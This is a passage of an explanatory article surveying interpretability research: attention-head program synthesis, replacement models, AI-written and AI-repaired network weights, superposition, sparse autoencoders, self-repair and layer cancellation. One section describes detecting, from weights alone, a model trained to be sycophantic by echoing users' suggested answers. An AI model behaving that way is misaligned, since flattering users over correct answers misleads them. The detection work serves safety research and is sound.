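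Sun and Toneva applied this to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 for pairs of one GPT-2 and one Pythia model. This fits earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because Sun and Toneva used those circuits to decide which components they could safely alter.

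If the method is reliable, it could save a lot of work. The high scores among Pythia models suggest that, for this task, explaining the model with 160 million parameters would also explain the one with 2.8 billion. But because the method relies on linear transformations, two networks that run the same program could get a low score if one stores its variables in a non-linear form.

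## Replacing learned parts with written code and editing weights directly

Another way to test a description is to replace the learned part with one built from the description and see whether the network still works. If the description leaves out something important, performance should fall.

In 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand and put them into InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of the model's own curve detectors is a neuron that responds to an arc at a particular angle. The researchers concluded that these neurons combine detectors for lines and smaller curves whose angles follow the arc, and they set the artificial weights using this rule instead of copying the learned values. The same rule covers every angle because the detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another.

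Few parts of a network are this regular, and writing replacements by hand is slow. Researchers have since used language models to write much of the replacement code.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4, write a Python program for every attention head in four small and medium-sized models. For each head, they

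1. recorded how much attention each token paid to every other token in a set of simple children's stories;
2. gave the language model a summary of the strongest connections and asked for a function that predicts the whole pattern from the text alone;
3. showed it the function's best and worst predictions and asked for one revision;
4. tested the programs on other stories and picked the one that fitted the head best.

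The whole library of 1,664 programs cost about $150 to produce.

The overlap score compares the real and predicted attention weights for every pair of tokens. It adds up the smaller of the two weights for each pair, then divides by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head divides its attention across three tokens as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program predicts 1, 0 and 0. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the score is 54 per cent, although the program has placed 70 per cent of the attention correctly.

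With the best program for each head, the average score was 69 per cent in GPT-2, 74 per cent in TinyLlama and 79 per cent in Llama-3B. A score of 74 per cent means the program places about 85 per cent of the attention correctly. An appendix gives lower averages for the same measure, 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. The programs fitted worst in BERT, whose heads can attend to later as well as earlier tokens.

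For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. The programs written for the heads themselves averaged only 46 per cent in GPT-2 and 28 per cent in TinyLlama. Many heads therefore seem to share a few general patterns, and a good fit does not show that a program captures what is particular to one head.

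Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with the programs' predictions in place of the real attention patterns, starting with the heads the programs fitted best. Replacing 25 per cent of heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads replaced.

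Deleting the same heads is a harder comparison to beat:

| Model | Predicting stories | Six question-answering tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Programs do better at every level tested | No clear difference until about half the heads are gone |
| TinyLlama | No clear difference until about a quarter are gone | No clear difference until about a third are gone |
| Llama-3B | Programs do better at every level tested | Programs do better |

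Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30 to 40 per cent of heads, because replacing that many did little harm to the models' question-answering. This conclusion is too strong for GPT-2, where deleting those heads harmed question-answering no more than replacing them with programs did. The story predictions are better evidence, since the programs preserved something in them that deletion removed.

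Many of the easiest heads to replace attend mainly to the first token. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to move has to put its attention somewhere, often on the first token. "Attend to the first token" is an accurate program for such a head but explains little about the model. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the scores rise with model size because heads in larger models have narrower roles, but a larger share of first-token heads would also raise the average. In GPT-2, the early layers were harder to fit than the later ones.

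The programs reproduce which tokens a head attends to but not what information it copies from them, so even a program with a perfect score would describe only part of what the head does. For example, a program that finds the previous noun does not specify whether the head copies the noun's meaning, grammatical number or position.

The programs also work from the raw text and can call grammar-parsing software, while an attention head compares vectors in the residual stream. A program can therefore predict a pattern correctly without identifying the variables that produce it. The D-RASP programs described earlier do identify those variables, because Huang and colleagues derive each comparison from the model's weights. So far, they have done this only in small models trained on one task.

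### Replacement models

Anthropic's replacement models, which its researchers used to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, instead replace the MLPs with a large set of features trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Only a few features are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. People can usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which is much harder with a single neuron.

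The substitute is not exact, so to study one prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the difference between the real MLP's output and the features' output. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The important measure is how much of the answer passes through the features and how much through the unexplained error terms. The method also doesn't explain why each head attended where it did.

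The result is a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that these graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object to substitutes of this kind in general. They argue that researchers have to impose their own abstractions to make a model readable, and that readers can then mistake these abstractions for the model's. They contrast language models with a simple scoring rule for chest-pain patients. Under this rule, an elevated blood test always adds one point and two points mean a faster referral, so staff can change one fact and know how the decision will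 be affected.

The objection applies most clearly to the labels people give to features. It is weaker where researchers have changed a feature and correctly predicted the effect on the original model, because that is close to the standard the scoring rule meets. The addition study only partly passed this test because one of its predictions about the new digit was wrong.

### Reading a network from its weights

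Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model can work directly with another network's weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identify what trained networks do, repair faulty ones and write new ones without any training. They call this weight-space programming. The paper attracted a lot of attention, and other researchers soon examined it in detail.

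Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that the eight experiments used several methods. Astra read raw numbers without any tools in only three of them, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it could run Python code, and in some it could also run the network.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated all eight experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. He wrote the grading rules in advance, made three to five attempts per network in most tests, and included untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent a purpose for them. The results for reading were:

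| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does this network play? | 4 of 4 networks | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does this image generator draw? | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| In what language was this text model's training data? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which of its attention heads copy? | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Found the main head in 15 of 15 attempts |
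| Which of two models is sycophantic? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

The networks and some of the conditions differed, so the table does not show which model reads weights better.

Astra's success with the games is less surprising given that pictures of the networks' first-layer weights show much of the answer. The inputs were the cells of a small grid, in separate layers with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to compute how strongly each network's first layer responds to each cell. In the resulting picture for Breakout, the weights for the agent lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves.

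Kundu's game networks had no such layout, because they read the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory. Claude correctly picked out the bytes with the largest weights, then often named the game by comparing them with published memory maps it remembered. This worked for Pong and Breakout. Claude recognised Freeway mainly from the output layer, which favoured every action that moves up. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no map that fitted, and all five answers were wrong. Kundu counts finding the bytes as reading the weights, but counts naming them as recall.

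Claude relied on prior guesses more heavily in a test with four standard control tasks. Kundu had added unused inputs and actions so that the networks' shapes would not reveal the tasks. In his first design, every network had 8 inputs and 4 actions, which is also the shape of a task called LunarLander, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. He changed the shape to 10 inputs and 5 actions, but that matched another benchmark, which Claude named in 21 of 28 attempts.

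In the other seven attempts, a minority of the total, Claude noticed that some inputs might be unused, and it answered correctly each time. One argument was that an input that is always zero never affects training, so its weights should still have their random starting pattern. Claude used this to count six working inputs from the weights and correctly named the task, Acrobot.

The same thing happened with the text models. Kundu removed the layers that connect the networks to actual characters and asked which language they had been trained on. Claude answered "English" all 15 times, so its five correct answers on the English model are not evidence that it read the networks. It had estimated that the model trained on Python code distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the others only 26 to 38, but it dismissed the difference. Astra got all six attempts right, although *Weight-Space Programming*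 (Maier, 2026) notes that its stated confidence was only between 0.48 and 0.62.

But these guesses have limits. Claude recognised all 10 untrained networks as untrained, often from the exact scale of their random weights. Kundu also tested copies of the trained networks with their hidden neurons reordered, which leaves the function unchanged. He considers this control weak because Claude reads the weights by row and column, and reordering keeps the same values in each input's row and each output's column.

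Both models did best at finding copying heads, or induction heads. Claude multiplied weight matrices to work out what each head attends to and what it copies, then checked whether the output of an earlier head matched what a later head attends to. It used this method, which comes from Elhage and colleagues, in all 15 attempts without any hint in the prompt. Kundu separately measured how strongly each head copies by running the complete networks on repeated random text. In every attempt, each head that Claude named copied more strongly than every head it left out, though it often included some that copied only weakly. So this operation can be found from the weights alone, without running the network.

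The sycophancy test used only three pairs of models. In each pair, Kundu had trained one model to answer correctly and the other to repeat the answer a user suggested. Claude picked out the sycophantic model by comparing how strongly the heads copy answer labels such as "A" and "B". It had the models' vocabulary and embedding, which Astra may not have had. Kundu did not ablate the heads Claude named to check whether they cause the behaviour. When Claude could also see attention patterns on texts of its own, it named different heads, which attended far more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic models.

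### Writing programs into weights

Writing a network from scratch reverses the problem, because the author chooses the program first. In CartPole, a network has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. One of Claude's networks computes

s = x + 1.7 × (speed of cart) + 19 × (angle of pole) + 3.5 × (speed of pole's rotation),

where x is the cart's position, and pushes right if s is positive and left if it is negative. If the cart is 0.2 to the left of centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right, with nothing moving, s is −0.2 + 0.95 = 0.75, so the network pushes right. Only six of its 4,610 weights and biases are not zero. Claude wrote it in one reply without testing it, and it got the maximum score in every test episode.

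Every network that Claude wrote this way in Kundu's experiments implements a known controller. The best of them matched or beat Kundu's longest-trained networks in three of five environments. In Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum, Claude's simple rule did worse than a briefly trained network. In a separate experiment, Claude could test its Acrobot networks in five batches of episodes. It found that its rule pushed in the wrong direction and reversed it. The corrected network had only four non-zero weights and outperformed the briefly trained one.

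Repairs were much the same. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill that is too steep for its engine. Kundu trained a network that always pushed right and never reached the top. After Claude's best edit, which changed 1.5 per cent of the weights, the network succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. The edit made one neuron compute tanh(1000 × velocity), which is close to 1 when the car moves right and −1 when it moves left. The network then used this signal to push in the direction of motion, and the signal was strong enough to override everything the network had learned.

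Kundu calls such edits grafts. In nine of ten cases across two tasks, Claude disconnected the learned neurons altogether. The edits show that Claude correctly diagnosed what the networks were doing wrong, but making them required little knowledge of how the learned weights caused the errors. Astra's edit to free a stuck car, reported by Takehi and colleagues, was more selective. It added a path that gets the car over a ramp and then switches off, leaving the trained network to drive.

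The most elaborate programs play Go on a 9 × 9 board. A group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are empty neighbouring points. Claude's networks copy the board position from each layer to the next, along with a score for each possible move. Neurons with exact thresholds add to a move's score if, for example, a neighbouring enemy group has only one liberty left. Some versions pass information about liberties along a group by one stone per layer, so the network's depth limits the length of the groups it can assess. The same limit prevents loops in RASP.

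Claude wrote a Go network without seeing any games, and the network won an average of 88.8 per cent of games against three weak trained networks. Astra's first network faced stronger opponents. It won 54 to 55 per cent of games against two small networks but only 26 to 43 per cent against one of its own size. After 50 batches of practice games, it won 70 to 79 per cent against the opponent of its own size.

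Maier concludes that these experiments show an ability to turn a hand-designed algorithm into working weights, but are not evidence of understanding weights produced by training. Kundu's results support this conclusion. Astra and Claude did the job of a compiler like Tracr, except that they also had to choose the program. Their networks are readable because they were written as programs. In most of Claude's Go networks, fewer than 2 per cent of the weights are non-zero, whereas nearly all the weights in an ordinary trained network are non-zero.

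### Stopping a language model's loops

In the best-known experiment, Takehi and colleagues had Astra edit a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Before the edit, the model scored 7.9 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and 93 per cent of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts but could not train it. Astra's edit raised the score to 48.1 per cent.

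Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a version that reasons productively and a version that loops. It averaged the model's activations over each kind of text, and the difference between the averages gave a loop direction, u. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron, multiplied by the neurons' activations. Astra changed each chosen vector w to

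w − α(u · w)u.

With α = 1, this removes the part of w that points along u. With α = 6, a neuron that used to add an amount a along u now adds −5a, so it pushes the model away from looping. Editing every neuron in two layers with α = 1 raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 per cent, while using a random direction instead of u gave only 12.5 per cent. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 neurons in each layer.

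ZhiW (2026) argues in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that this edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem. Goedecke thinks a competent human researcher would have used the same approach. Barry showed that a conventional algorithm can make most of the choices involved in the edit. He used the layers that Astra had chosen, but selected the neurons and the size of each change with linear programming, which finds the best values that satisfy a set of linear conditions. The conditions required the edit to push hard against u on looping text and barely at all on productive text.

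Kundu's replication reached a similar result in another way. His prompt did not mention looping, but Claude found the problem in its first batch of practice answers. It then edited the model's output instead of its middle layers. It reduced all the logits by the same factor, lowered those for "Wait", a word that kept recurring in the loops, and raised the logit for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. The edits compare as follows:

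| Edit | Tested by | Weights changed | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Barry | 0 | 7.0 per cent |
| Astra's edit | Barry | 130,188 | 50.9 per cent |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | Barry | 16,291 | 51.7 per cent |
| Linear program, direction from automatically labelled loops | Barry | 16,271 | 47.8 per cent |
| None | Kundu | 0 | 6.7 per cent |
| Claude's edit after 50 batches | Kundu | 6,144 | 58.1 per cent |
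| Only the reduction of all logits | Kundu | 1,024 | 20.9 per cent |

Reducing all the logits makes the model's choice of words more random, much as raising the temperature setting does. This reduction alone accounts for just over a quarter of Claude's improvement in the 50-batch run and nearly all of the improvement on a separate test of following instructions.

Astra and Claude thus stopped the loops by changing different parts of the model. Claude considered removing an internal direction but decided against it, because the difference it measured between looping and finished answers also reflected ordinary reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. In Kundu's data, that difference was almost at right angles to the directions Claude edited. Fixing a behaviour with an edit therefore does not establish what caused it. Similarly, swapping the parasitic carry changed Llama's sums but did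 not show that the model carries digits when it adds.

Neither edit gave Qwen new mathematical knowledge. In Kundu's tests, every MATH-500 answer the original model finished was already correct. Both teams also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, but neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that made a meaningful difference.

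## Why variables and operations blur in large networks

Ordinary training does not reward a network for being as tidy as the ones Claude wrote by hand. In large language models, many variables share the same neurons, several heads can share one operation, and some layers partly undo what the previous layer did. Some of these complications are in the networks themselves, while others come from the methods researchers use to look for variables and would appear even in a tidy network.

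### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is the best-studied complication. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, examined it in tiny networks that squeeze a list of feature values x into fewer numbers h and then try to recover it:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and adding b raises or lowers each result.

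*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of storing three colours in two dimensions. One way to do this is to place the directions 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). With b set to zero, the readout for each colour is its own value minus half the sum of the other two, and ReLU then removes anything negative:

| Red, green, blue | Stored as h | Readout before ReLU | Readout after ReLU |
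|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single colour perfectly. When two colours occur together, they interfere: each weakens the other, and a faint one can disappear. How much this interference matters depends on how often features coincide. If each colour is present 5 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of the inputs with any colour have more than one, compared with 57 per cent if each is present half the time.

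Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in trained networks. When five features of differing importance were usually all present, a network with two dimensions gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The same kind of network without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

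These features were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. But large networks have a lot of room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

In the colour example, the first number in h is a neuron with several meanings, since red raises it while green and blue lower it. Such neurons can also occur without superposition. In the rotated max network described at the start, each input neuron mixed two variables although there were enough dimensions for both. Those variables could still change independently, whereas the colour network's features interfere with each other. If it is storing green at 1 and a researcher adds 0.4 of red, the readout for green falls to 0.8. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps between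 features can be much smaller, so a stored feature may be almost a variable in the sense used here.

Superposition also blurs the connections between features. Suppose a later neuron needs only the red feature and therefore reads the direction (1, 0). Calculating its connections from the weights will also give connections of −0.5 from both green and blue, which serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such weights as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model more broadly.

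### Do sparse autoencoders find the features?

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need another way to find the features. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers call the entries in this list latents. In the standard version, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the latents' values),

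where λ sets the cost of using latents. The hope is that the cheapest accurate reconstruction will use the network's own features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose features they knew. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 features, which were random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations. When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When every feature was equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200. The activations fitted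 the theory of superposition exactly, so the failures were due entirely to the autoencoders.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal sparse autoencoders with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions did nearly as well on standard tests. On whether a written description of a latent predicts when it is active, they scored 0.87 and the normal ones scored 0.90. On making targeted edits to the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the model's features.

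These results do not show that trained latents are no better than random ones. In one of the restricted versions, each direction could still move about 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room for a lot of learning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also describes a harder test on the indirect-object task, in which researchers had to make the model behave as if the sentence had been different by changing only a few latents. Trained latents did markedly better than random directions on this test.

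The penalty on using latents also causes an error called absorption. Suppose a network has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". If each latent matched one of these directions, both would be active on "short", for a total penalty of 2. If the second latent instead used a direction that combines both features, the first could be inactive on that word. The reconstruction would still be perfect and the penalty would fall to 1, so the penalty favours a "starts with S" latent that misses a word starting with S.

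Shi and colleagues report this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", and a latent for the word "short" carried the information about its first letter instead. Removing the "short" latent reduced the correct letter's lead over the others by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5 logits. The two directions in the simplified example don't overlap, so absorption can occur without superposition.

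Explaining variance may also be the wrong goal. Shi and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two parts, one of which held only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping this small part for the corresponding part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the larger part. A tool designed to reproduce as much variance as possible could therefore succeed and still miss the part that most affects the output.

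Imperfect latents can still be useful. In another experiment in the survey, a classifier built on Pythia-70M had learned to predict people's professions from their gender. A person read descriptions of the 67 latents that influenced its predictions and deleted the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy for the group it had classified least accurately rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, while deleting 55 random latents had no effect.

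### A variable on a curve

Even a perfect list of single directions would describe some variables badly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach only 46 characters, so the word would fit. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to work out the character count itself.

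A program would store a character count as one number, but Claude stores it as a position along a curve in the residual stream. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation between the average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Ten features from a learned dictionary divide the curve into overlapping stretches. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65.

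The curve is a compromise between giving every count its own dimension and placing all the counts on a straight line. Separate dimensions would take up 150 dimensions, while a single line would have to be very long to keep neighbouring counts far enough apart for later layers to distinguish them reliably.

A curve also makes it easier to detect the end of the line. Imagine that counts and line widths both lie on a circle, as numbers do in the networks for modular addition. An attention head can rotate one of them by five places and compare the two, which gives

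cos(w(width − count − 5)).

The result of the comparison is highest when exactly five characters remain. If the count and the limit both lay on straight lines, the comparison would multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that rotate the real, more complicated curve in this way. One head responds similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and the sum of all their outputs distinguishes all the values. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

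The operation "count the characters" is also spread across a group of heads. Five heads in the first layer each add a piece that lies roughly along a straight line, and the pieces form the curve only when added together. These five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads in the second layer, for 11 in all, raises this to 0.97. The second layer therefore refines the first layer's estimate instead of taking a new step.

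Interventions support this account. Replacing the count in the six-dimensional space changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". Removing that space from an early layer substantially hurt the model's performance only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the ordinary sentence about aluminium diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break, as they had predicted. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

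The count is therefore a variable by the definition used here, though an imprecise one, because classifiers trained to read it are typically off by about five characters. A short program, "break the line if the next word does not fit", describes the behaviour well. The program description fails only if one expects a variable to occupy a single direction and an operation a single component. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the complexity added by ignoring the curve, since ten features and all their interactions take much longer to describe than one curve and a rotation.

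In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for many other variables in Llama-3.1-8B, including temperatures, colours and days of the week. Moving the activations gradually from one value to the next changed the model's output gradually. Sparse autoencoders usually broke these curves into many overlapping pieces, using far more latents than the curves had dimensions.

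Bhalla and colleagues argue that several disappointing results arise because networks represent some variables along curves. Two sparse autoencoders may divide the same curve differently, so their latents won't match. Pushing the activations along one latent's direction takes them off the curve, which may be why such edits often work poorly. This explanation is plausible for variables such as dates and counts, but it can't account for the failures on artificial data, where Korznikov and colleagues made every feature a single straight direction.

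### Components that cover for each other

Deleting a needed instruction usually breaks a program, but language models often partly compensate for a deleted component. Researchers call this self-repair, and the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit are an example.

*The Hydra Effect* measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. It compared a layer's direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with its total effect, which is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

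Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

In the second change, a later MLP stops cancelling the removed layer's effect. Suppose the layer adds x to the answer's logit and the MLP responds by adding −x. Removing the layer removes both terms, so the output stays the same even though no backup has replaced the layer. Measuring only the output can't distinguish this case from one where a backup did replace it.

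Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, across several model families.

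Part of self-repair comes from layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining contributions are scaled up. Suppose an answer has a logit of 10 and one head provides 0.5 of it. If ablating that head makes the divisor 2 per cent smaller, the new logit is about 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

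The amount of repair also varies greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model does better without the head. An average over many prompts can therefore hide that the same ablation does serious damage in one sentence and none in another.

Self-repair makes ablations hard to interpret, and it also complicates what a complete description should include. The description would have to cover both the intact model and its responses to damage, even though this kind of damage never occurs in normal use. It isn't obvious why training produces these responses. One suggested cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, but *The Hydra Effect* reports self-repair in a model trained without it.

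### Layers that undo the previous layer

RASP programs and compiled networks use layers as successive steps. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers in real models often partly oppose each other instead. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other.

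The two layers' outputs could have opposed each other by coincidence, so Patrawala and colleagues changed the first layer's contribution. The second layer's opposition strengthened when they increased that contribution and weakened when they reduced it.

The correction applies only to some directions. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to a small change in each direction of its input. For some of the directions that the previous layer had used most, the response was about −1, which roughly cancelled that layer's contribution (1 − 1 = 0). For others, the response was about 0.5, which increased the contribution by about half (1 + 0.5 = 1.5).

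They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", a layer might add both "thousand" and "million" as its scale, and the next might remove the wrong one. They did not test this interpretation. Whatever the reason for the cancelling, a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds after one layer may be gone after the next, so anyone looking for variables can't infer from a feature's presence in the stream that the model later uses it.

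The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the best-known work on circuits, including the indirect-object study, used GPT-2, so those findings about how computation is divided among layers may not carry over to newer models.

Other experiments suggest that many layers depend only loosely on each other. In *The Hydra Effect*, ablating one attention layer typically changed the direct effect of just one later attention layer and left the others almost the same. The paper also cites earlier research which found that image networks with a residual stream behave like collections of shallower networks. Patrawala and colleagues mention evidence that language models can tolerate having some of their layers swapped, which would break a program in which each step needed the result of the one before.

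One explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda discuss. If each layer slightly improves the current prediction, a later layer will correct some of the damage from an ablation, as it would any other error. The line-breaking study partly fits this idea, since the second layer sharpens the first layer's count.

But models use layers as successive steps in some tasks, such as following a chain of variable assignments. Researchers therefore have to establish for each behaviour whether a layer corresponds to a step.

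### Is there a short description to find?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large networks have no short mechanistic description. This is plausible because a language model's answers depend on a huge number of separate facts, idioms and exceptions, most of which can't be derived from the others. Any program that reproduced all of the model's behaviour would have to contain them.

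However, a short program can use a large table. The rule for looking up a word in a dictionary is short no matter how many words the dictionary contains. An induction head's rule is also short, and it works for any pair of tokens. The argument is therefore weaker against short descriptions of the operations a model performs on what it has learned than against a complete description of everything it has learned.

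Researchers who still hope for a full account mostly see the obstacles as technical. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition is noisily simulating a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, the larger network could be described cleanly, but it has more parts than the real one, so the description would be short only if its connections followed regular patterns. Gurnee and colleagues think that dictionary features may already describe a model's computation correctly but with needless complexity, and that finding structures such as curves can simplify the description. They found the curve for one behaviour by hand and call this an existence proof rather than a general method.

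Barez and colleagues distinguish this "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete mechanistic understanding, from a "pragmatic" kind that judges methods by how well they perform on safety-related tasks. Pragmatic researchers don't need to settle the dispute, because deleting latents made the profession classifier fairer whether or not those latents were the model's true units.

The failures of sparse autoencoders do little to support Hendrycks and Hiscott, because the same failures occur in artificial systems that have a simple description. Backup heads and layers that cancel each other are better evidence for their view, because an accurate description has to include them, which makes it longer. Even so, failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists, because no algorithm can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object.

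Shi and colleagues report a small preliminary test, from May 2026, of how well current descriptions of latents predict what a model will do. A language model had to work out which of three to five similar latents would steer another model's response to a prompt. A perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. With examples of text that activated each latent, the score was 0.457. Adding information about which later latents each one influenced improved it to 0.381. Adding the words that each latent promotes improved it further to 0.355, which is still less than a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score.

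## Networks trained to have few connections

If networks blur their variables because each neuron has so many connections, a network with few connections should have clearer variables. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which they call channels. Spreading one variable over many neurons uses up scarce connections, so training should favour keeping it in one place.

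### Training and pruning

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first and reduced the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero by the end. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be non-zero, so the results may not be due to sparse weights alone.

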